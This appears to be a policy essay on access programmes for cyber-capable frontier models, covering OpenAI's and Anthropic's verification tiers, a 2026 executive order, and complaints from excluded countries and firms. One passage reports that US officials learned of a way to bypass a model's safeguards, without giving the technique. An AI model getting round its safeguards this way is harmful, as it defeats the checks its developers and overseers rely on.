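| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised trial attacks, building exploits |
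| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised trial attacks, building exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Trial attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic includes Claude Mythos 5.2 in all three of its tiers, so a volunteer with a passport and a paid subscription can apply for a successor to the model that only Glasswing's members had in April. At her tier, the model will still refuse to build exploits. OpenAI gives individuals less access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

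### Applying to OpenAI

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. She must first secure her account with a physical security key, a small device that confirms she is the one signing in, and then complete an identity check. In April, this check meant sending a photo of a government ID to a contractor called Persona. OpenAI may also ask about her employer and her planned work. An organisation applies through an administrator. Red involves stronger verification.

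Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria, because two reviewers could easily disagree about how much a particular consultant strengthens the ecosystem.

After approval, OpenAI's systems can still block a request or send it to another model. Approval does not exempt a customer from having its data stored, since a company needs records to investigate misuse. Users can't pass their access on to their own customers.

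A user can lose access just by switching off the required account security. In August, OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian edition of its application form for organisations, contained much broader contract terms, which let OpenAI suspend or end access at its "sole discretion", without a refund. They also made the customer pay, without limit, for third-party claims if someone misused the customer's login details. A large bank can insure itself against such claims, but a two-person security firm might reasonably decide not to sign.

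OpenAI also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Removing them was sensible if the fault had let people in without a proper check. But users who had done nothing wrong still lost a tool they may have relied on, and to regain access they had to meet whatever conditions applied when they reapplied.

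Applicants can't really appeal a failed identity check. Support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it, and an applicant can try again only if the system offers another attempt. Support staff previously described a stricter rule. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a refused user quoted a reply that verification "does not support retries or appeals", even though the website kept prompting the user to retry.

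### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give a legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants describe their security work and state that they have certain protections in place. For Defense Access, these protections are multi-step login and replacing API keys at least every seven days. Stricter rules take effect on 15 December 2026.

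For Red Team Access, Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants. A security testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one can instead show all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certifications
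- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

This is the most specific of the three programmes described here, and the alternative route lets a good firm qualify without an expensive accreditation. But Anthropic warns that matching a description does not guarantee approval. In October, it also listed grounds for refusal that applicants can do little about, including the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

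Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier without new approval for the current models, so the organisations Anthropic had invited kept an advantage over those that now have to apply.

The company aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An applicant for a higher tier who qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while waiting, which is a sensible way to reduce the harm of a slow review. According to AppSec Santa (2026), Claude blocked one researcher's work one morning in the spring and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon, which suggests that the basic check can be very quick.

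By default, Anthropic stores members' data, and people review the activity its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data storage for Claude Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work, so Anthropic has less data to examine if one of their employees misuses the model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

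A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic describes no appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. It has a form for approved users who think the safeguards have wrongly blocked a task, which it mentioned in an email posted by Fintable (2026). Approved users can therefore contest a blocked request more directly than refused applicants can contest their refusal.

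### Applying for GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's life-science models help with work such as analysing genetic data and planning experiments. Only institutions can apply for access. OpenAI's *Request access*, as it stood in July, set three criteria: legitimate research with clear public benefit, good governance, and strict control over who can use the model. Good governance included measures against misuse by the institution's staff and a named person responsible for safety. The person who submits the form also has to pass a government ID check.

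GPT-Rosalind's "clear public benefit" requirement means that a reviewer at OpenAI has to assess the research as well as the researcher, and decide whether a laboratory's project is beneficial enough. This is closer to reviewing a grant application than to checking an applicant's identity. A security team, by contrast, qualifies for Daybreak by doing authorised defensive work, and nobody has to judge the value of the software it defends.

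By late November there were two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as suitable for everyday work such as reviewing literature, and Research as suitable for frontier biology, with the strongest models. Discovery has stricter monitoring, although its model is less capable. OpenAI does not explain why, but it may be relying more on monitoring where it has checked users less thoroughly. Approval covers only internal work by authorised staff. Before anyone can use the model, an owner or administrator of the organisation must accept the terms and authorise activation.

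Organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI. Laboratories at American universities can use a separate academic plan, which the lead researcher applies for. A university laboratory in Brazil has no equivalent plan available and would have to apply as an ordinary institutional customer. If OpenAI refuses, the applicant can follow the instructions in the decision notice, ask Support what to do next or submit a new application.

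### Two ways a check can fail

Any check on applicants can admit someone who will misuse the model or refuse someone who would have used it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them mean harm, and the check correctly classifies 95% of each group. It refuses 95 of the 100 misusers and admits five. It also refuses 495 of the 9,900 legitimate applicants, so more than four in five of the people it refuses are legitimate.

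The same check would admit far fewer misusers from a short list. If only 200 people applied, two of whom meant harm, the chance of admitting even one misuser would be about one in ten. A programme for thousands of people therefore has to expect some misuse, even if its check is as good as a small programme's. A programme that offers a powerful hacking tool may also attract a larger share of criminals than an ordinary service.

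A stricter check admits fewer misusers but refuses more defenders. Suppose a new version catches 99% of misusers but accepts only 80% of the defenders who apply. It admits one misuser instead of five, and refuses 1,980 defenders instead of 495. Since it keeps out 1,485 more defenders to stop four more misusers, it is worthwhile only if one misuser would do more harm than about 370 defenders would do good. This may well be true for a model that can take down a power grid, but it probably isn't for one that explains how a piece of malware works. That is a good argument for light checks on the lower tiers and demanding ones on the higher tiers.

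Letting people try again has a similar effect. If everyone the original check refused applied once more, and the second result did not depend on the first, only about 25 honest applicants would still be refused, but about ten misusers would have got in, twice as many as before. This gives companies some reason to limit retries and to keep the details of their checks secret. But in practice, an honest applicant whose type of passport the software can't read will fail every time, while a criminal can come back with a better forgery. An appeal to a person who looks at new evidence would help the honest applicant more than another automated attempt.

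Real checks are probably less than 95% accurate at predicting misuse, because they mostly establish who someone is. An employee of a respected firm can have a valid passport and still plan to sell what she finds. Knowing her name may deter her, and makes it easier to ban her afterwards. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that OpenAI also relies on other safeguards. If monitoring stopped four of the five misusers in the first example before they did any damage, it would achieve as much as the stricter check without refusing anyone else.

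Outsiders can't work out the error rates. OpenAI's figures of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams were goals as of April, and the two companies' pages on these programmes don't give the number of refusals. Even that number wouldn't show how many refusals were mistaken. The share of refused applicants who were accepted on a later attempt would give a rough idea, at least of the mistakes that applicants managed to correct.

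### Who has trouble qualifying

Independent researchers can get into the lower tiers but normally no further. Anthropic lists bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, among the people Defense Access is for. But an expert with ten years' experience building exploits for authorised tests can't apply for Red Team Access in her own name, while a less experienced colleague can use it through an employer. The companies have some reason to treat organisations differently, because an organisation can supervise its staff, control their computers, and has more to lose if one of them breaks the rules. But those are reasons to require equivalent safeguards from an individual, and neither programme offers individuals a regular way to provide them.

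Anthropic invites volunteers who maintain open-source software to apply, but an informal project has no business registration number, so each maintainer has to apply separately and pay for a plan. Those who contribute under a pseudonym also have to reveal their legal names to the company. Part of OpenAI's answer is to scan projects' code for free and give them the results, without requiring them to qualify for a special model. By April, this scheme had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. It helps maintainers who only want their code checked, but they can't direct the scan as an approved user could.

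The identity check is hardest on people whose documents or country a company doesn't accept. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI tells people elsewhere that it may expand the programme and that they can still use ChatGPT, but this doesn't help defenders whose requests ChatGPT refuses. Even an accepted document can fail for technical reasons. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, who described himself as a certified bug bounty hunter, said his national ID and passport checks kept failing. Another user replied that the check had worked on an Apple device after causing trouble on Windows and Android. These individual complaints don't establish how common the problem is, but nothing in them suggests that the software had detected a dangerous applicant.

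In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI announced in September that it would commit $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. This may greatly help a town water company that can't afford the model or doesn't know how to use it. It would do less for a researcher who has no employer and whose passport is rejected by the verification software, because she needs another way to prove her identity.

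## The US government's trusted partners

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their own application schemes, but during 2026 the US government became increasingly involved in deciding who could use their strongest models. It first got early access for itself.

### Agreements to test models before release

On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. The agreements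 also allowed testing in classified settings, which helps if a test draws on secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work.

These agreements made the government an outside evaluator and left the companies to choose their other early users. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) pointed out that the government's reviews could affect how and when a model reached the public, although officials were not blocking releases.

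### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that extended the government's role from testing models to helping choose who receives them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary three-part framework.

- *Designation*: a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model, meaning one that passes a classified threshold of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides.
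- *Government access*: the developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
- *Trusted partners*: the developer and the government together select the organisations that get early access. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. It does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days. Without an end date for the partners' stage, early access would become a restricted release.

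The aims are also too broad to determine who should get access first. Almost any large technology company could claim to promote secure innovation, and the order contains no eligibility criteria or priority ranking.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. The technology industry and others in the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order therefore states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. But this clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause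 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order also names some organisations that company-run schemes can easily miss. It directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to make security tools easier to get for operators of critical infrastructure such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". These tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members partly by how many people an attack could affect, and a rural hospital would rank low on that measure even though an attack could kill its patients. But the order reserves no places or money for such hospitals.

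A rural hospital usually can't repair the software it buys, so it might gain more from the clearinghouse that the order also set up. There, the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes.

### The June directive against Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order used export controls, which limit the technology foreigners can get from American companies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

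The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and reported that other public models could find them without a bypass.

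Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of research on the model, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The government may have had secret evidence, but the evidence outsiders had seen was weak.

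On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter. The group contained more than 100 American institutions, including major corporations and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, and the foreign members had to wait longer.

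For several days, approved organisations could use the less restricted model while the public could not use the one with stricter safeguards. This is defensible if the bypass of Fable's safeguards was serious, because Anthropic can watch a hundred known organisations much more closely than the hundreds of millions of people it had offered Fable to. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic believed, there was little reason to keep Fable from the public.

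The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

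### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, but the government asked for a limited preview. The preview began on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the request as "bad news".

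OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it did not reach the company's "critical" level of hacking risk. The government had not finished its framework, so the choice of early users and the length of the preview could not follow its rules. About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the preview ended after about two weeks.

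Some of Trump's allies objected. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Critics on both left and right concluded that the government had started to license models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument from the right on the day the preview began. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. It argued that no single step amounted to a licence, but that OpenAI had good reason to comply because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

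That is a plausible reading of OpenAI's decision, though the summer's evidence is one directive and one delayed launch, both of which ended within three weeks. An ordinary licensing system would also protect a developer with published conditions, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, none of which OpenAI had. Without them, a company has to guess what will satisfy officials and may restrict its model more than they would have required.

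### Whether officials approved names or were only told them

Accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview differ on who chose the users. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean it sent officials a finished list. AsiaOne reported that only customers the administration had approved could use Sol, which would mean officials had a veto.

On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the latest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that future rollouts would require the government's explicit approval of the partners. The administration had launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, that week, and one source said it would put the White House in charge of clearing companies for access. A White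 House official denied that the administration approves releases and told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The evidence that officials approved recipients is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic referred to an "approved set of providers" and could not restore their access until the Commerce Department allowed it. Earlier in the year, the White House had also turned down about 70 companies that Anthropic wanted to admit to Mythos Preview. The official's denial is hard to reconcile with this, unless it covered only public releases.

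There is less evidence for GPT-5.6. No published document shows an official adding a name to OpenAI's list or removing one. CNBC's account of Gold Eagle relies on an anonymous source and goes beyond the executive order. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates finding and fixing flaws, and a different section covers the choice of trusted partners.

A company may treat a list it shares as a request for approval. If an official had questioned one of the 20 names, OpenAI would have had good reason to drop it, even if no one had a formal veto. Who made the decision still matters to an organisation that was left out. The organisation can ask OpenAI to reconsider a decision OpenAI made, but if an official made it, OpenAI may be unable to explain the refusal or even admit who was responsible.

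CNBC thought the government's moves had left the future of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt, but both companies kept widening access. In August, for example, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its product for businesses, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Applicants for Anthropic's highest access tier, Specialized Access, at least know in advance that government officials will take part in the decision.

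### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that officials would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it. The order made the tests for hacking ability classified, but not the framework. A White House official said the administration did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

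On 4 August officials took a selected group of companies through the text. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, while companies without an invitation did not learn what it contained. People briefed on the meetings gave journalists some details, most of which appear in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- A covered frontier model is a closed one, which people can't download, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
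- The framework leaves out open models, which people can download and run themselves.
- During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, instead of early versions.

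According to Axios, it was also unclear which trusted partners would get models early, and whether any foreign government would qualify.

Nolan took the limits on employees' access to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some use of their new model while the government examined it. If so, the review would temporarily narrow the access gap between the company and outsiders, but only by reducing the company's access. It could also slow the company's safety work on the model. The limits might have less effect if the company had already used the model for months before submitting it, which is possible because the government asks for nearly finished versions.

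Excluding open models reduces what trusted partners gain from early access, because their head start is useful only until attackers get something comparable. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If a foreign developer lets everyone download a model that strong, an American bank still waiting for approval faces better-equipped attackers. The government can't control such a model through a partner list, but it could consider the model's likely release date when deciding how long to hold an American model back.

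Nolan reported that some companies that make open models saw an advantage in being excluded from the review, but others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The signatories argued that secrecy helped the largest AI companies, whose staff had seen the rules, while smaller developers had to work without them. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still private. It was still private on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether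 it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Companies that wanted to become trusted partners were no better informed. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. Applicants to Anthropic's verification programme can read which documents to send, whereas anyone seeking trusted partner status has to find an official to ask. This is much easier for a company with a lobbyist in Washington than for the rural hospitals named in the order.

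### Why officials might choose better than companies

The government knows some things about attacks that no AI company can find out. In June, Senator Mark Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him in a private briefing that in authorised tests Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes the remark and its context. Warner is a politician relaying someone else's findings, so his account is weak evidence of exactly what the model did. But Anthropic could not have run such a test on its own authority.

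Secret information could also change who should get a model first. Suppose the NSA learns that foreign hackers are preparing to attack a particular make of water pump. Officials could move the small firm that writes the pump's software ahead of a bank with a hundred times as many users. An AI company that ranked applicants by the number of people an attack would affect would put the bank first, and it couldn't know this was a mistake without the NSA's information.

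Officials also have public authority that a company lacks. Governments routinely decide questions such as whether to protect a hospital or a bank first, and Congress can question officials about those decisions or change the law, whereas Anthropic's executives answer mainly to its owners. An official can also nominate a town water company for early access even if it isn't an important customer of any company.

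Several critics accept much of this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, grants that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the government's test of when a model becomes dangerous as a sound foundation for a mandatory system. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

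The need to protect secret information justifies keeping some of the framework private, but not all of it. Officials might for this reason hide the details of a test, or refuse an applicant without giving the full reason. They could still publish what kinds of organisation can apply, how long a decision takes and how many applicants they have refused. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The FDA similarly keeps companies' data on unapproved drugs confidential but publishes the criteria it applies.

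### Secrecy, favouritism and appeals

In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported that this happened. If it had, the Democrats might never have found out, because the administration hasn't published a list of partners or the criteria for choosing them.

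Officials can also favour one developer over another. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, the administration was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to call it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress considers the dispute a reason for suspicion but acknowledges that the restrictions may have been legitimate. With so little published evidence, outsiders can't tell a real security concern from retaliation. The lack of evidence also harms the government when it acts properly, because it can't easily show that it did.

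Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in June that the administration was "deciding company by company" who got the newest models, without law, process or oversight. She has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give a civilian-led body the main role. That body could still ask the NSA for advice on threats, and it could probably publish its rules more easily, since secrecy is not central to its work. But it might act more slowly in an emergency, and moving the decision would not by itself prevent political favouritism.

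The government has apparently also reduced what the public can learn about the models themselves. A few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. Those assessments could have helped outsiders judge whether a model was dangerous enough to keep from the public.

Requiring both a company and the government to approve applicants may reduce favouritism, because each can reject the other's friends, but it also gives deserving applicants two chances to be refused. Suppose each wrongly refuses one in ten deserving applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree, 19% of deserving applicants will be refused instead of 10%. Appeals are therefore more important under joint selection than when the company decides alone.

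The executive order provides no appeal and states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. De Mooy proposes written reasons and an appeal to a different authority for developers whose models the government restricts. She also proposes that officials publish the criteria for choosing organisations, which would help a community bank decide whether to apply. But a bank that officials left out would still need its own right to learn who had refused it and to have someone else review the decision.

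## Objections from those left out

### How Europe waited for Mythos

Two weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, at least five large American banks had Claude Mythos Preview. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European financial institution that had it, TechCentral reported on 21 April. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get the model, but he thought it right "that access is limited for now".

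In late April, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called on the EU to demand access to Mythos Preview. It argued that European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model, according to The Next Web. Computer Weekly reported that British banks received the model at the end of that month. In early May, the euro area's finance ministers discussed the matter. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) describes worries that European companies would be open to attack and would fall behind American competitors.

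OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its new models. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco, and Anthropic then agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. But an ENISA spokesperson said in The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed."

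On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners. The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order apparently did not cover. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the participants that lost access, but Outlook Business reports that it was invited and then refused access. The second account fits better with the unfinished negotiations. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then selected partners had been able to use that model for three months, and ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported.

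### Whether access depends on alliance

The objection from excluded countries has three premises. The first is that banks and hospitals everywhere depend on flawed software and face the same attackers. The second is that a model like Mythos Preview makes a real difference to their defence. The third is that their access depends on their country's relations with Washington, which are a poor indicator of how many people they protect or how well they would guard the model.

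Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Cut Off* that three pressures will limit access to frontier models. Developers fear misuse, and fear that rivals will train cheap imitations on a model's answers. They are also short of computing capacity, so one more paying customer is worth less to them than to a company selling ordinary software. And the US government, once it has a say in who gets a model, may use that as leverage in disputes about trade or defence. Leicht proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access, so that a company that broke the contract would lose power to its data centre.

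The June order supports part of this argument. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, concluded that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. Anthropic's own terms also restrict access by location. According to heise online, JPMorganChase cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models because of those terms.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that governments and companies increasingly treat access as a matter of national security, which lets a small group decide who gets it without public debate. It warns that allies can lose access to a model overnight, and asks who sets the conditions and what recourse refused applicants have. But its description of the excluded as "all countries other than the US" is too broad. Britain had Mythos Preview within weeks, and the members that joined in June included Samsung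 and South Korea's internet security agency, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. Alliance with the US seems to have made organisations eligible for access, but not to have determined how long they waited.

The EU also has some power. The Next Web reported that the EU's AI Act could not compel an American company to share a model, but RUSI points to two articles of the act that let the EU's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them. A Commission spokesman had said that the EU would use these powers to get Mythos "if needed" once they took effect in August. ENISA got the model a month after that, though the Commission credited "constructive engagement". Even if the threat helped, the powers are meant for checking a model's risks and would not entitle a Spanish bank to search its own code with Mythos.

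### What access was worth

The premise that access makes a real difference can be tested. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. He counted the flaws that each firm disclosed in each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and estimated, leaving aside random variation,

log(1 + *N*) = *f* + *m* + *β* × *G*

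*N* is the number of flaws, *f* is the firm's usual level, *m* is whatever affected all firms in that month, and *G* is 1 for a member once it had access and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *β* is 0.784, so access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2, which is about 36 more flaws per member each month. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Members fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before.

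Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, but Mosk found no sign that the rules, or how firms used them, had changed around the launch. Chinese firms also had their own AI tools. On a test of building working attacks, Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the goals and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models, achieved 21.4%. Mosk's result therefore measures the advantage of having the best model over having a weaker one, which is the advantage excluded countries complain about.

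Excluding Chinese firms is easier to justify than excluding European ones. Chinese law requires a company to report flaws in its products to a ministry within two days, so a Chinese member would have had to keep telling its government about flaws that had not yet been repaired. But excluding Chinese firms also leaves people outside China who use Lenovo computers or Huawei equipment with products that nobody has searched for flaws with the best tool.

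Anthropic's best answer to the other countries is that software fixes reach users everywhere. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a bank in Lisbon gets the update when a bank in Chicago does, and neither has to run the model. This is a good reason to admit software makers first, wherever they are. It doesn't explain why five American banks could use the model to search their own systems in April while no euro-area bank could. Anthropic may have had another reason, such as the work of checking foreign applicants, but that would apply to Britain as well as to Germany.

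### Poorer countries

European governments could send officials to San Francisco, but poorer countries may not have that option. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May that emerging and developing countries may be "disproportionately exposed" because attackers look for weak defences, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*. Channel Africa applied the warning to African countries, where digital finance is growing quickly and institutions rely on technology from elsewhere. A commentator at afrikacentrl admired Project Glasswing but asked who would protect Africa's systems if a coalition of American companies controlled the defence. The commentary is one writer's opinion and the IMF's warning is a forecast, so neither shows that attacks on poorer countries have risen.

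IMF head Kristalina Georgieva thinks rich countries must help poorer ones because the financial system is too interconnected to tolerate weak links. In The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, she also reminded governments that "patching costs money". A central bank with two security engineers would probably benefit more from money to install existing fixes than from a model that finds new flaws.

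RUSI expects exclusion to push poorer countries towards models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Singapore, a wealthy country, is already building its national programme on one from Alibaba. A foreign government can't withdraw these models, but the test scores above suggest that, at least in June, they were much weaker at this work.

### Rivals and their customers

Some banks without access to Mythos Preview asked whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage, and a source told TechCentral that the question would probably reach the US Treasury. The banks' objection assumes that the model is useful for business, that a firm that gets it first stays ahead after others have it, and that Anthropic could have given JPMorganChase's rivals access at little extra risk.

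The chief executives of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs both confirmed on earnings calls in April that their banks had the model. This shows that access had some value as a signal to investors, but not that either bank won business with it.

Mosk's study offers some evidence on whether a short head start matters. He compared Glasswing members with 26 large firms outside China that were not admitted at launch, including banks and security companies. By the end of May, members were disclosing about 40% more flaws than the other firms' record would predict. The estimate is uncertain, and one of his two statistical tests could not rule out that access had made no difference. Disclosures by firms outside the original group rose after the June expansion, which suggests firms can catch up once they have the model. None of this measures sales or profits, so the evidence that early access gives a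 lasting commercial lead is weak.

A short lead can become a lasting advantage if the same firms get it with every release. If a developer releases a new model every six months and always gives it to the same firms two months early, those firms will have the better model a third of the time. Leicht expects something like this, with most users getting full access to one generation only when the next is already on its way to a select group. ENISA was an early example in September, when it had Mythos 5 but not 5.1.

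The clearest commercial effect in Mosk's data was on independent bug bounty hunters, who had no access to Mythos but had to compete with security teams that did. Those who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, though an earlier trend may explain part of the drop. For a typical researcher in this group, the drop amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. These researchers were as likely to stay active as before, and they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other firms' code as they had before the launch.

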